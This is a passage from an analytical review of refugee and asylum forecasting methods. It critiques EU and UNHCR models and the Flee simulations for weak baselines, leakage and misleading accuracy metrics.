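| 20 largest flows | −30% | −2% | 4% | 5% |
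| 100 largest | −19% | −3% | 4% | 1% |
| 500 largest | −5% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 largest | 4% | 10% | 13% | 12% |

According to the abstract, the method beats persistence at horizons from three to twelve months. This holds for the broadest group of flows, but for the 20 largest, the model did slightly worse than persistence at three months and only 4% to 5% better at longer horizons. These 20 flows, which include Syrians going to Germany and Venezuelans going to Spain, matter most to governments. Boss and colleagues think the gains are larger for small flows because these have fewer large shocks.

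If applications are seasonal, persistence is also a weaker baseline at six months than at twelve, because a six-month forecast uses January's figure to predict July's, while a twelve-month forecast uses the same month of the previous year. Adding a historical mean or a seasonal baseline would show how much of the skill remains. In Somalia, the mean of all past months was much harder to beat than persistence.

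Boss and colleagues compare groups of predictors but don't rank individual ones. Adding Google search data to the economic and conflict data made little difference on average. A model with only Google data usually did worse than the others, though it beat persistence for the 20 largest flows at six and twelve months. This last result is useful because search data are available within a day, whereas many economic statistics take months to appear.

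The elastic net, the method Carammia and colleagues used, failed badly in this test. For the 20 largest flows at one month, its error was more than 10²⁰ times that of persistence, because a few forecasts were extremely large. Boss and colleagues used a version that assumes a Poisson distribution. This normally means forecasting the logarithm and converting it back, so an unusual input can produce a forecast that is far too large. Their result therefore isn't evidence that the weekly system has the same fault. A person checking the forecasts would spot such errors at once, but an automatic system needs a limit on how large a forecast it can issue.

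Tree models can't forecast far above the highest value in their training data. When Syrian applications in Germany reached record levels in 2015, a random forest trained only on the previous 50 months of that flow was bound to forecast too low. Boss and colleagues, like Carammia and colleagues, treated each pair of origin and destination countries separately, so neither test shows whether a model would work for a country of origin that was absent from its training data.

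### Expert judgement and the EU's migration pact

EU law now requires longer forecasts. Under the Pact on Migration and Asylum, adopted in May 2024, the European Commission must report on migration by 15 October each year and include a projection of arrivals for the next year. The report helps determine which member states count as under migratory pressure and can therefore receive help from the others, such as money or the relocation of asylum-seekers.

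*Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for forecasting irregular border crossings. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's research centre. They forecast the total number of crossings on each of five routes over the next 12 months, and give a range instead of a single number. The data come from Frontex, the EU's border agency, which counts detections, so one person can appear several times.

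Their earlier model, which used only data, couldn't produce consistently accurate forecasts. The new one is a neural network whose only inputs are the year, the month and a number representing the judgement of migration analysts. This number is 0 if analysts expect crossings below one standard deviation of past values for that calendar month, 0.5 if they expect between one and two, and 1 if they expect more. If the standard deviation for June is 5,000, a value of 1 means analysts expect more than 10,000 crossings. The network turns this rough forecast into a range.

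Bosco and colleagues tested the method on 32 overlapping 12-month periods between February 2021 and August 2024. For each period, they trained the network only on earlier months. They calculated the analysts' judgements from the crossings that actually happened, rather than asking analysts for them, and averaged them over each half-year to imitate the imprecision of human experts. They also tried rounding these averages to 0, 0.5 or 1.

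| Route | Outcomes within the range, averaged judgement | Outcomes within the range, rounded judgement | Reported error, averaged judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 0.5% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 0.5% |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 2% |
| West African | 20 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 3.5% |
| Western Balkan | 19 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 4% |

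The judgements came from the outcomes, so the test has leakage. It usefully shows that the network can turn a roughly correct judgement into a reasonable range, but it gives no evidence that analysts can make a correct judgement a year ahead. Rounding the judgements also simulates only small human errors, whereas a real analyst might expect a quiet year just before a record one.

The reported errors are small partly because Bosco and colleagues measure only the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge of the forecast range, and count zero if the outcome falls inside it. With a range of 50,000 to 100,000, an outcome of 51,000 has no error, and one of 100,500 has an error of 0.5%. A very wide range would have zero error. The paper also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, and its 32 periods overlap so much that they contain less than four years of separate data.

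On the West African route, crossings after 2020 exceeded anything on record, rising to as much as a hundred times earlier levels. The forecasts for the later periods were too low even when the judgements were taken from the outcomes. Raising the maximum judgement from 1 to 1.2 increased the number of outcomes within the range from 20 to 26. But Bosco and colleagues made this change after seeing the results, and an analyst working in advance would have had no good way to choose between 1.2 and, say, 3.

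I still think the idea is sensible, because analysts may know about a coup or a new border agreement long before it affects the figures. The Pact's yearly deadline would make a proper test easy. The Commission could record each analyst's judgement when it issues the October projection, and a year later anyone could compare the forecast with the outcome and with a persistence forecast.

### How quickly forecasts recover after a break

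A model that is refitted often should recover from a structural break sooner than one that isn't, but it can't recover immediately, because forecasts issued before the break can't be changed and new data arrive late. If a model forecasts h months ahead and its data arrive d months late, forecasts for at least the first h + d months after the break use only data from before it. With a three-month horizon and a two-month delay, that is five months. Frontex data are usually two to three months late, so a projection for the next 12 months has to reach about 15 months past the latest data.

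After that, recovery depends on how much old data the model still uses. Suppose applications have been steady at 120,000 a month and suddenly halve to 60,000. The table shows how much three simple one-month forecasts would overestimate applications, assuming no reporting delay.

| Months of data since the break | Persistence | Mean of the last 12 months | Mean of the last 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|
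| 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 55,000 | 58,800 |
| 6 | 0 | 30,000 | 52,800 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 45,600 |

Machine-learning models can recover from a break in the data faster than a simple average can if one of their inputs follows the change. But with only a few observations since the break, a model has little data to estimate new relationships.

The halving in this example resembles what happened after the EU and Turkey agreed in March 2016 to stop irregular migration to Greece. Detected crossings on that route fell from 27,343 in March to 4,324 in April. Asylum applications across Europe fell about six months later, from a monthly average of 123,308 in the year to September 2016 to 63,170 in the following year.

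Carammia and colleagues write that their system usually adapts "with a short delay", but they don't say how long the delay is. Their test begins more than a year after the agreement and about seven months after the drop in applications became visible, so it doesn't cover the drop itself. The weakest forecasts for Syrians in Germany still came near the start of the test, and they attribute these largely to the drop. The first 12-month training window included about half a year of the higher figures from before the drop, so the delay after a change this large may have been well over six months.

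The pandemic is a cleaner test because border closures cut applications sharply in early 2020. Boss and colleagues chart three-month forecasts for Pakistanis in Italy, Sudanese in France and Venezuelans in Spain, examples they picked from cases where the model beat persistence overall. Even so, all three forecasts were much too high during the closures, and the forecasts for Venezuelans in Spain stayed too high afterwards. If the closures first affected the March figures, the forecasts for March, April and May had already been made, so at least three months of forecasts could not have taken the closures into account. Boss and colleagues don't report when the errors returned to normal.

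Fast adaptation can also make forecasts less accurate if the break is temporary. Suppose 1,000 people apply every month, nobody can apply for three months, and then applications return to 1,000. A three-month persistence forecast is wrong for six months, because it predicts 1,000 during the closure and zero for the three months after it. A fixed forecast of 1,000 is wrong for only three months. In April 2020, nobody could have told from the application data alone which approach would turn out better.

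The fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 was another break, and far fewer Syrians applied for asylum in Europe afterwards. Several European governments also paused decisions on Syrian claims, which would have disrupted the recognition rates that the weekly system uses as an input. Both studies' data end years earlier, but Boss and colleagues have published their data and code, so researchers could extend the test to 2025 and count the months until the model did better than persistence again.

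### Why success in Europe may not carry over

Long journeys make asylum applications in Europe easier to forecast than flight across the nearest border. Boss and colleagues note that people may take several months to reach their destination and apply. During that time, forecasters can track crossings along the route. For example, crossings fell six months before applications did. When a war starts, people may cross into a neighbouring country within days, and forecasters have no earlier border figures from which to predict their arrival.

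Applications also depend on how governments treat asylum-seekers. *The externalities of immigration policies on migration flows* (2024) estimates that when a government adds a country to its list of "safe" countries of origin, it receives 29% fewer applications from that country's citizens. Some of those deterred apply elsewhere. A model could forecast this change well without being able to forecast how many people will flee.

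Administrative capacity also affects the figures. An office that can register 1,000 people a week will report about 1,000 applications even if 3,000 people are waiting. This makes the series smoother and easier to predict during a surge, when the true number matters most. Some arrivals are never counted as asylum applicants. In 2022 the EU gave most people fleeing Ukraine temporary protection, which didn't require an asylum application, so even a perfect forecast of applications would have missed most of them.

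Henningsen points out that flight to Europe is only a small part of the world's displacement, because most people who flee their country go only to a neighbouring one. UNHCR's risk models therefore count people by the country they leave, wherever they go. These models borrow the change-point method from Carammia and colleagues.

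## The UN refugee agency's risk models

UNHCR has developed two models that forecast a level of risk instead of a number of people. One covers 219 countries, and the other divides 25 African countries into squares about 55 km across. Both cover only people who fled abroad, so neither forecasts internal displacement. Before this work, UNHCR's staff jointly identified the countries most at risk. The agency then had no systematic, data-based warning system, according to its *Global early warning system on forced displacement*, a page about a completed pilot project.

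Henningsen, who built the country model, argues that categories are more reliable than exact numbers, because flight has complex triggers and displacement statistics are uncertain during a crisis. Often an agency mainly needs to know whether a flow will be large enough to require a response. But flows of 30,000 and 3 million people a year fall into the same top category, so a planner can't use the forecast to decide how many tents to buy.

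### How the country model works

For each country and month, the model gives a probability for each of three classes:

- a sudden increase, when the flow is above a threshold and has just passed an upward change point
- a steady flow, which covers every other flow above the threshold
- a low flow, below the threshold

Henningsen repeats the exercise for thresholds of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 people a year, each converted to a monthly figure. The lowest is about 167 people a month, and the highest is the level at which several agencies would have to respond. A first exodus from a peaceful country and a jump in an existing crisis both count as sudden increases, so the results don't show how well the model forecasts onsets.

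The monthly flows are themselves provisional estimates, some of which come from a model that uses conflict data, as UNHCR's *Nowcasting Brief #1* explains.

The inputs are 95 indicators of conflict, politics, the economy, food prices and natural hazards. Past displacement is not one of them. The indicators include conflict forecasts, whose errors carry over into the displacement forecast.

Principal component analysis then compresses the 95 indicators into five weighted sums that retain about 90% of their variation. Henningsen found that models with these sums consistently did better than models with all 95 indicators. But the method retains the largest differences in the data, which may not be the ones that best predict flight. Many of the largest are probably lasting differences between stable and fragile countries, so a sudden warning sign in one indicator might hardly change the sums.

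Three sets of gradient-boosted trees each compare two of the classes, and a formula combines their results. Let a be the probability of a sudden increase rather than a steady flow, and b the probability of a sudden increase rather than a low flow. If the three comparisons are consistent with one another, then:

P(sudden increase) = 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

With a at 10% and b at 20%, the probability of a sudden increase is about 7%.

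### Log loss and the missing persistence baseline

Log loss works the same way with three classes, using the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Henningsen reports that about 3% of cases are sudden increases, 33% steady flows and 64% low flows. A forecaster who stated those three shares for every country in every month would have a log loss of about 0.76. The same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.48, adding up the squared errors for the three classes. These baselines give the model's skill at the 2,000 threshold:

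| Months ahead | Log loss | Skill | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 66% | 0.12 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 63% | 0.14 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 59% | 0.16 | 67% |

The model can clearly identify which countries produce refugees, but that is easy. Afghanistan had a large flow last month and will probably have one next month, while Iceland will not. A model that separated steady from low flows perfectly, but gave every country the same 3% chance of a sudden increase, would have a log loss of only 0.13, half the published figure of 0.26. The published score is therefore no evidence that the model can forecast a surge.

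A much harder baseline would use last month's class. To turn that into probabilities, a forecaster would look up how often countries in each class moved to another one. These invented shares fit the published split of 3:33:64:

| Flow last month | Sudden increase | Steady flow | Low flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Below the threshold | 2% | 1% | 97% |

This persistence baseline would have a log loss of 0.24, slightly better than the model's 0.26. If only 80% of the flows above the threshold were steady the next month, with the other shares adjusted to keep the same overall split, the baseline would score about 0.43 and the model's skill would be 40%. Henningsen compares the model only with a forecast that always names the most common class, so its skill over persistence could be good or negative.

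There is reason to expect persistence to do well. In *Early Warning for Forced Displacement*, an early draft about a yearly version of the model, Henningsen and Del Panta (2023) found that the number of refugees already abroad was by far the most important input for forecasting refugee flows, and concluded that past displacement was still the best predictor of future displacement. The monthly model apparently doesn't use past displacement, so last month's class would give a forecaster information that the model lacks. At six months that information would be older, so the model has the best chance of adding something there.

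### Scores at higher thresholds

The log loss is lower at higher thresholds. At the threshold of 25,000 people a year, it is 0.19 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.17 for forecasts six months ahead. Henningsen infers that larger crises leave stronger signals in the data, and concludes that the model can reliably identify major crises several months ahead.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Fewer countries exceed a higher threshold, so the outcome is easier to guess. If the split at 25,000 were 1% sudden increases, 9% steady flows and 90% low flows, using those shares as the forecast probabilities every month would give a log loss of 0.36. The model's log loss of 0.19 would then give a skill of 47%, lower than the 66% at the 2,000 threshold. Henningsen gives the split for only one threshold, so readers can't calculate the actual skill at 25,000.

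It is also odd that the six-month forecasts score slightly better than the one-month forecasts, since sudden changes should be harder to forecast further ahead. This is probably because the scores depend mostly on countries that hardly ever change class, and partly on luck.

### Sudden increases and calibration

Henningsen reports areas of at least 0.79 under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but doesn't report the precision-recall area for the test months, or the recall or precision for sudden increases.

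A model with an area of 0.79 can still produce many false alarms. In a typical month, about seven of the 219 countries would have a sudden increase. If the model's scores for these countries and for the others followed two bell curves of equal width, a warning level that caught half of the increases would also produce about 27 false warnings.

UNHCR's technical brief on the gridded model reports that the country model predicts sudden increases with an accuracy of over 80%. This is unimpressive, because a model that never predicted a sudden increase would be about 97% accurate.

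Calibration is also weaker than it first appears, although Henningsen describes it as strong overall. To measure it, Henningsen groups forecasts by their stated probability, compares each group's average probability with how often the event happened, and averages the gaps. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 10 percentage points for sudden increases at the 2,000 threshold, one month ahead.

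An average gap of 10 points is large for sudden increases, which happen about 3% of the time. A forecast can be too low by at most the true frequency, so most of the 10 points must come from forecasts that were too high. If the rate was also 3% in the test months, the model's average forecast probability must have been at least 7%, more than twice the actual rate. The average gap is only 3 points at the 25,000 threshold, but sudden increases above that level should also be rarer.

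The gap in the worst group is much larger, at 27 points for the lowest threshold and 61 points for the 5,000 threshold. Some of these groups may contain only a few forecasts, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the charts also show overconfidence, especially when the model stated a risk of 30% to 50%, so planners have reason to doubt a 40% warning.

One step in the calculation may explain part of this. Henningsen first calibrates each pairwise probability, using the test data to do so, and then shifts it so that a chosen cut-off, c, becomes 50%:

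new p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(c))

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If the cut-off were 10%, a calibrated probability of 10% would become 50%, and one of 5% would become 36%. The adjustment makes it easier to sort countries into classes, but the result is no longer the chance that the event will happen. A simple fix would be to recalibrate the final probabilities on months before the test.

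### Four months of tests

The published tests use four time windows, from March to June 2024, and cover 876 combinations of country and month. If the usual 3% of these were sudden increases, there would be about 26. Because the months are consecutive, most countries were probably in the same class throughout. Henningsen notes that the scores were stable across the windows, but almost any method would produce stable scores over such a short period.

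The test does not include the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 or the start of Sudan's war in April 2023. Hindcasts could have been run for both, although there would have been little earlier data to train the model on.

The model had little data to learn from, but the exact amount is unclear. Henningsen describes the data as 46 months from January 2020 to October 2024, but that period contains 58 months. The figure of 46 is probably right, because the stated total of 10,074 observations equals 219 countries times 46 months. The starting year may be a misprint, since January 2021 to October 2024 is exactly 46 months. In that case, the model had a little over three years of data before the first test month, with very few new wars in them.

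The yearly version had a longer record, from 2009 to 2022, but still could not classify sudden increases correctly. Henningsen and Del Panta's test for 2021 included seven sudden increases in refugee flows and five in internal displacement. The model classified all 12 as steady flows, and it predicted four sudden increases where none occurred. Yet its overall accuracy was 88% for refugees and 82% for internal displacement.

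The model did classify those 12 cases as places with substantial flows, which is of some use. Twelve cases from one year are also too few to draw a firm conclusion, and Henningsen has since changed the method considerably. But the 2025 paper doesn't include the same simple table of predicted and actual classes, so readers can't tell whether the change solved the problem.

The draft also reports that the model gave countries with no refugees abroad a low risk of a sudden increase, and that the predicted risk jumped once even a small number had left. This is reasonable on average, since most such countries stay peaceful, but it means the model would tend to give a low risk to a country just before its first war.

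### A test of new crises

Another team, EconAI, has scored new crises separately. Its members include the researchers behind the conflict forecasts in Henningsen's model, and it presented a yearly model at a workshop in March 2025. The slides, which UNHCR (2025) published, define a crisis as more than 500 people per million inhabitants fleeing a country in a year. A crisis counts as new if the country was below that level the year before.

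There were 52 new crises between 2019 and 2023. EconAI showed the results for a strict warning level and a loose one:

| Warn when the stated risk exceeds | New crises caught | New crises missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 45 | 1 |
| 2% | 39 | 13 | 167 |

At the strict level, nearly every warning was correct, but the model missed 87% of new crises. At the loose level, it caught 75% of them, but four out of five warnings were false. An agency that accepted about 33 false alarms a year could use the loose level to decide where to look more closely, but it could not send supplies to every country flagged.

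Many of the 52 cases were probably rises in asylum applications rather than new wars, and some countries had been only just below the threshold. EconAI found that the most abrupt cases usually followed a year with many deaths in fighting or displacement close to the threshold. Crises without either were much harder to forecast, though news articles and Google searches about migration added some warning.

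The same team also forecast the number of people moving between each pair of countries. The model's error was 89% smaller than persistence's where nobody moved, but only 6% smaller for flows above 10,000 people. According to the slides, the model is not for sudden spikes. It is a different model from UNHCR's, but a planner would need results of this kind to judge the country model.

### The gridded model

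The second UNHCR model is part of CLIFDEW-GRID, a project the agency leads with the University of California, Irvine. It is meant to anticipate displacement linked to slow changes in climate, such as drought, but the numbers it predicts include all refugees and asylum-seekers registered by UNHCR, most of whom fled conflict. UNHCR estimates which grid square each person left because many registration records give only a district or region.

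Leaving out internal displacement excludes most of the people who flee. In these 25 countries, about 89.1 million people were internally displaced between 2009 and 2024, compared with 10.4 million whom the agency registered after they crossed a border, according to UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* (2026), a companion report for aid organisations.

The data cover 6,221 squares from January 2010 to September 2025, which gives almost 1.2 million monthly observations. Nobody left in 90.5% of these observations. The model forecasts movements one, three or six months ahead and sorts them into three classes: small (up to 10 people), medium (11 to 500) and large (more than 500). Large events make up less than 0.3% of the data.

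Unlike the country model, the gridded model uses up to 12 months of past displacement in each square, and past conflict rather than conflict forecasts. It also uses data on climate, food security, population and distance from the border. UNHCR found that climate data raised the area under the precision-recall curve for large events by up to 5%, a useful but modest gain for a project about climate.

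The modellers compared several methods. LightGBM, a fast type of gradient-boosted trees, treats each square in each month as a separate row of data. One neural network treats the map like a video with 80 monthly frames and detects patterns across neighbouring squares and months. Two other networks process the months in order and keep a memory of earlier conditions. An ensemble takes a weighted average of all these forecasts. The final system uses LightGBM for small and medium movements and the ensemble for large events.

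### Results against persistence

This time UNHCR does report a persistence baseline. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for forecasts of 2024 and 2025.

| | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium events, persistence | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Medium events, LightGBM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Large events, persistence | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Large events, LightGBM | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
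| Large events, ensemble | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

For large events, the score of 0.49 at six months is more than double that of persistence and far above the score of a random ranking, which would be less than 0.003. For small movements, every method scores above 0.99, but only because so many squares are always quiet.

On another measure, persistence does surprisingly well. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

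F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For forecasts six months ahead, the F1 score over all classes is 0.65 for persistence, 0.60 for LightGBM and 0.67 for the ensemble. At three months, the ensemble and persistence are practically equal. F1 measures whether a model puts squares in the right risk class, while the area under the precision-recall curve measures how well it ranks them by risk, so LightGBM can rank squares better than persistence and still classify them worse. People who use a map with one colour for each risk class rely on the classification.

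The overall precision-recall areas don't equal the average of the three class areas, weighted by class size or not. For LightGBM at six months, the plain average of the class areas is 0.74, but the published overall area is 0.64. At one month, the overall area is higher than the average. The class-level results are safer to use because it is clear what they measure.

An earlier version of the model beat persistence more clearly on F1. In the workshop slides, UNHCR reports 0.79 for LightGBM and 0.74 for persistence on forecasts six months ahead. That version had six classes and covered only the 1,785 squares with any displacement on record. If this record included the test years, the selection was a form of leakage, because a forecaster could not have known in advance which quiet squares would have their first displacement and so belong in the data.

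Test data may also have leaked into the current ensemble. The technical brief says that UNHCR set the weights for combining the models on separate validation data, but the companion report says that it used the test data. If the companion report is right, the ensemble's scores are somewhat too high. The effect is probably small compared with the gap between 0.22 and 0.49, but it could easily explain the ensemble's narrow lead over LightGBM at six months.

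### How many large events were new

The area under the precision-recall curve may also make persistence look worse than it is. A machine-learning model gives each square a probability, so its precision and recall can be plotted as a curve across many warning levels, while a persistence forecast that only names a class has a single point. When events are very rare, the area for that forecast, calculated as average precision (the label on UNHCR's chart), is roughly its recall times its precision.

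Persistence predicts about as many large events as happen, so its precision and recall should be similar. If UNHCR scored its predictions as classes rather than probabilities, an area of 0.22 implies that both were about 47%. UNHCR's companion report says that the final system correctly predicted just over 53% of large events up to six months ahead, and that it had more misses than false alarms, so its precision was higher than its recall. On these figures, the model is better than persistence, but by a much smaller margin than the difference between areas of 0.49 and 0.22 would imply.

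A fairer baseline would rank the squares by how many people left in the last observed month. It would be as simple as persistence and would have a full precision-recall curve. For many ranking methods, average precision is close to the value at which precision equals recall, so this baseline might score nearer 0.45 than 0.22.

The same estimate suggests roughly how well the model predicts new surges. If persistence caught 47% of large events, then 47 of every 100 happened in squares that had also had one six months earlier. The model caught about 53 of the 100. If it caught 42 of the 47 repeats, it caught only 11 of the 53 new surges, or about one in five. If it caught fewer repeats, it must have caught more of the new surges. UNHCR could measure this directly by scoring the two groups separately.

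Even the second group would contain few true onsets. A square can have a large event in March, none in August and another in February. UNHCR finds that most spikes last no more than three months, so a six-month persistence forecast will often miss a spike and then predict one after it has ended. A model given 12 months of past counts can learn that such places have repeated spikes. This is useful, but it would not help in a place without earlier displacement.

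### Where the forecasts were weakest

As an example of success, the companion report maps the model's August 2024 forecasts for February 2025. The model correctly put the highest risk in Darfur in western Sudan, Burkina Faso, parts of eastern Congo and the Lake Chad basin. By August 2024, Sudan's war was 16 months old and refugees had been leaving the other areas for years, so a map of that month's departures might have looked much the same.

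UNHCR also grades each square by its precision-recall area over the test period. At three months, all 5,320 squares without displacement received the top grade, but this is little evidence of skill because a forecast of no displacement would have been right in all of them. Of the 202 squares with high displacement, 149 also received the top grade. That result is more encouraging, but UNHCR gives no equivalent figure for persistence.

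Accuracy was highest in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, where large outflows tend to occur in neighbouring squares and the model has more past cases to learn from. It was lowest in the Lake Chad basin and parts of West Africa. UNHCR says this is because large events there tend to be isolated and are rarer in the historical record than those in East Africa.

The two explanations are hard to separate, but either would make a new war harder to forecast. A first outbreak has no local record, and its first large outflow may well come from a single town. If the model is weaker where there are few past cases, it will probably be even weaker where there are none.

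The modellers write that their models "struggle with the large displacement situations—precisely the events of greatest humanitarian concern". They suggest using scenarios and expert judgement alongside the forecasts, because large events are rare and most spikes are short.

The data would allow a more demanding test than the one for 2024 and 2025. UNHCR could train the model on the years up to 2022, then forecast departures from Sudan starting in April 2023, when fighting broke out in the capital, Khartoum. The model might do reasonably well in Darfur, which people had been fleeing for many years. The results for the squares around Khartoum would show much more clearly whether it can forecast flight from a place where large-scale war is new.

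## Refugee simulations that depend on conflict forecasts

The systems described so far learn from records of past displacement, but a place entering its first war has few or none. Agent-based modelling instead uses written rules for how people flee. A modeller places simulated people, called agents, in the towns where fighting breaks out, and the agents follow the rules as they travel along a map of the roads. The rules don't require local displacement records, so a modeller can use them from the first day of a new war.

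The modeller has to supply the course of the conflict as an input to a refugee simulation. The simulation then produces a conditional forecast, an estimate of where people will go if the war takes that course. A planner who wants to know how many refugees to expect next year needs an unconditional forecast, which also accounts for the chance that no war starts.

### How Flee works

Suleimenova, Bell and Groen (2017), in *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations*, set out a procedure for building such simulations quickly with a program called Flee. The modeller first draws a network of conflict towns, other large towns and refugee camps abroad, and takes the road distances between them from an online map. The program then repeats these steps for each simulated day:

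1. It adds as many agents as the rise in UNHCR's count of registered refugees that day.
2. It places each new agent in a town that has already had a battle, choosing larger towns more often. A town that has had one battle remains a conflict zone until the end of the simulation.
3. It decides who moves. An agent in a conflict zone always leaves, one in a quiet town leaves with a probability of 30%, and one in a camp with a probability of 0.1%.
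4. It picks a road for each agent who moves. The chance of taking a road is proportional to the attractiveness of the place at the other end, divided by the distance. Attractiveness is 0.25 for a conflict zone, 1 for a quiet place in the same country and 2 for a place abroad.
5. It lets agents who reach a new place after less than 200 km that day move again.

Suppose a town has roads to a camp abroad 200 km away, a quiet town 50 km away and a conflict zone 50 km away. The weights are 2/200, 1/50 and 0.25/50, so 29% of those leaving head for the camp, 57% for the quiet town and 14% for the conflict zone.

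Suleimenova and colleagues found no empirical evidence for these numbers and chose them by intuition. They didn't adjust them to fit the data because they thought doing so could make Flee less applicable to other wars. When they later varied the numbers, most made little difference, but raising the 30% chance of leaving a quiet town reduced the errors.

### The 75% figure

The researchers ran hindcasts for Burundi (396 days from May 2015), the Central African Republic (820 days from December 2013) and Mali (300 days from February 2012). They measured the error on each day as

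E = Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ| / R

where sᵢ is the simulated number of refugees in camp i, rᵢ is the number UNHCR had registered there, and R is the total registered in all camps. A refugee in the wrong camp counts twice, once as missing from the right camp and once as extra in the wrong one. An E of 0.5 therefore means that 25% of refugees are in the wrong camp. E stayed below 0.5 after the first 12 days in all three countries, which is why Suleimenova and colleagues report that Flee predicts more than 75% of destinations correctly.

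Much of the information behind that figure would not have been available to a forecaster at the start of the war:

| Quantity | Where it came from | Known at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Total refugees each day | UNHCR registrations | No |
| Places and dates of first battles | Conflict records from ACLED | No |
| Border closures and reopenings | UNHCR reports | Rarely |
| Opening dates of new camps | UNHCR reports | Sometimes |
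| Roads and town populations | Maps and censuses | Yes |
| Share of refugees in each camp | Flee's simulation | This was the forecast |

Flee's agents arrive late because they set out on the day the real refugees registered at a camp. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied every camp's simulated count by the same factor so that the total matched UNHCR's. The 75% therefore measures only how well Flee divided a known number of people among the camps. If an agency expected 50,000 refugees and 200,000 came, each camp would have only a quarter of the places it needed, even if Flee had divided the 50,000 in the right proportions.

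Forecasting destinations is still useful, since an agency has to decide which camps to expand. Suleimenova and colleagues compared Flee with three simple methods, but only one of them also used the true total. It took each camp's share of refugees on day 7 or day 30 and assumed that this share would never change. Flee's skill over that baseline was:

| | Shares fixed on day 7 | Shares fixed on day 30 |
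|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 6% | 21% |
| Central African Republic | 55% | 66% |
| Mali | 50% | 49% |

These are good results for the Central African Republic and Mali. In Burundi, E peaked at about 0.48 after the first days, and the day-7 baseline's average error was only about 6% larger than Flee's. That baseline probably also placed about three-quarters or more of the refugees in the right camps.

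Flee also used information about later events that the baseline lacked. Two of Burundi's five camps opened around day 90 and day 101, so a forecast based on day 7 could not include them. In Mali's case, Burkina Faso reopened its border on day 32, two days after the researchers set the later baseline. In practice, an agency would also update the shares as new registrations came in, which would make the baseline much harder to beat. But the comparison also disadvantages Flee in one way, because its average includes the first days of each war, when its errors tended to be large. The baseline's average excludes those days.

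### Replacing recorded battles with forecasts

Using Flee for a war in progress requires a forecast of where fighting will happen next. When Save the Children used it during the crisis in Ethiopia's Tigray region, the charity's experts described how the conflict might develop. *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events for use in forced migration models* (Xue, Schincariol and colleagues, 2025) uses a random forest instead of experts to forecast the fighting.

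Their model forecasts fighting in each town from local geography, wealth and population, whether the town had fighting on each of the last 31 days, and conflict in the other towns over the past week and month. They trained it on the five years before each war. One version forecasts whether each town will have fighting on each day, and the other forecasts the date fighting will start there and assumes that it then continues.

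Xue and colleagues tested both versions on the three earlier wars and on South Sudan, for 604 days from December 2013. They compared the conflict forecasts with a coin toss and with a random guess that used the true share of days with fighting. Both baselines are weak, and a forecast that fighting would continue in the towns that had it the previous month would have been a much better test.

Even so, the daily forecasts were not much better than chance in Mali and South Sudan, where the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was close to the random baselines. It was 0.78 in Burundi and 0.65 in the Central African Republic, compared with 0.5 for random guesses. In South Sudan the model correctly predicted only about 6% of the days with fighting. In Burundi it correctly predicted most days with fighting, but about six out of seven warnings were false.

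Such poor conflict forecasts should make the refugee forecasts worse. The table shows Flee's average E with recorded conflict and with forecast conflict, using the newer of two sets of movement rules.

| | Recorded conflict | Daily forecasts | First-fighting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Burundi | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| South Sudan | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Central African Republic | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

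Accuracy fell as expected only in the simulation of the Central African Republic, where the error was 52% higher for daily forecasts and 25% higher for first-fighting forecasts. Xue and colleagues suggest that the conflict forecasts became less accurate over the simulation's 820 days. Schincariol, who also worked on this project, later judged that even 12 months is probably too long to forecast reliably how a conflict will develop.

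In the other three wars, the error fell by 12% to 49%. A nearly random forecast of South Sudan's fighting is unlikely to be more useful than the actual record. Xue and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the conflict forecasts and the change in Flee's error. They suggest that the conflict records may have gaps, that Flee may represent fighting too simply, or that UNHCR's counts may be incomplete.

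Another possible explanation for the improvement is that false alarms partly cancel a delay in Flee, whose agents reach the camps late. Xue and colleagues appear to have scored the counts without the earlier correction for this delay. If the model wrongly forecasts fighting in a quiet town, agents there leave at once instead of having a 30% chance of leaving each day, so they may reach the camps sooner. If this explains the improvement, it might not carry over to the next war, because the two errors might not offset each other there.

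Xue and colleagues also describe an E of 1 as an error of 50%, and so call their simulations "at least 70% correct". This conversion works when the simulated total matches the real one, because every misplaced refugee then counts twice. When the totals differ, it overstates accuracy. If no simulated refugee reached any camp, E would be 1 and the forecast would count as 50% correct.

The averages also hide how the simulations performed in the first weeks, which are the most relevant to a new war. In South Sudan under the older rules, the first-fighting version had an E of 0.8 to 1 at the beginning and less than 0.2 from the middle onwards.

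Even when these simulations use forecast conflict, their forecasts are conditional, because each simulation starts on a date when the researchers knew a crisis had begun. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't yet estimate how many people a future conflict will displace. Another simulation they describe, by Mehrab and colleagues, has the opposite limitation, since it forecasts the number of refugees each day but not where they go.

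### The hard problem

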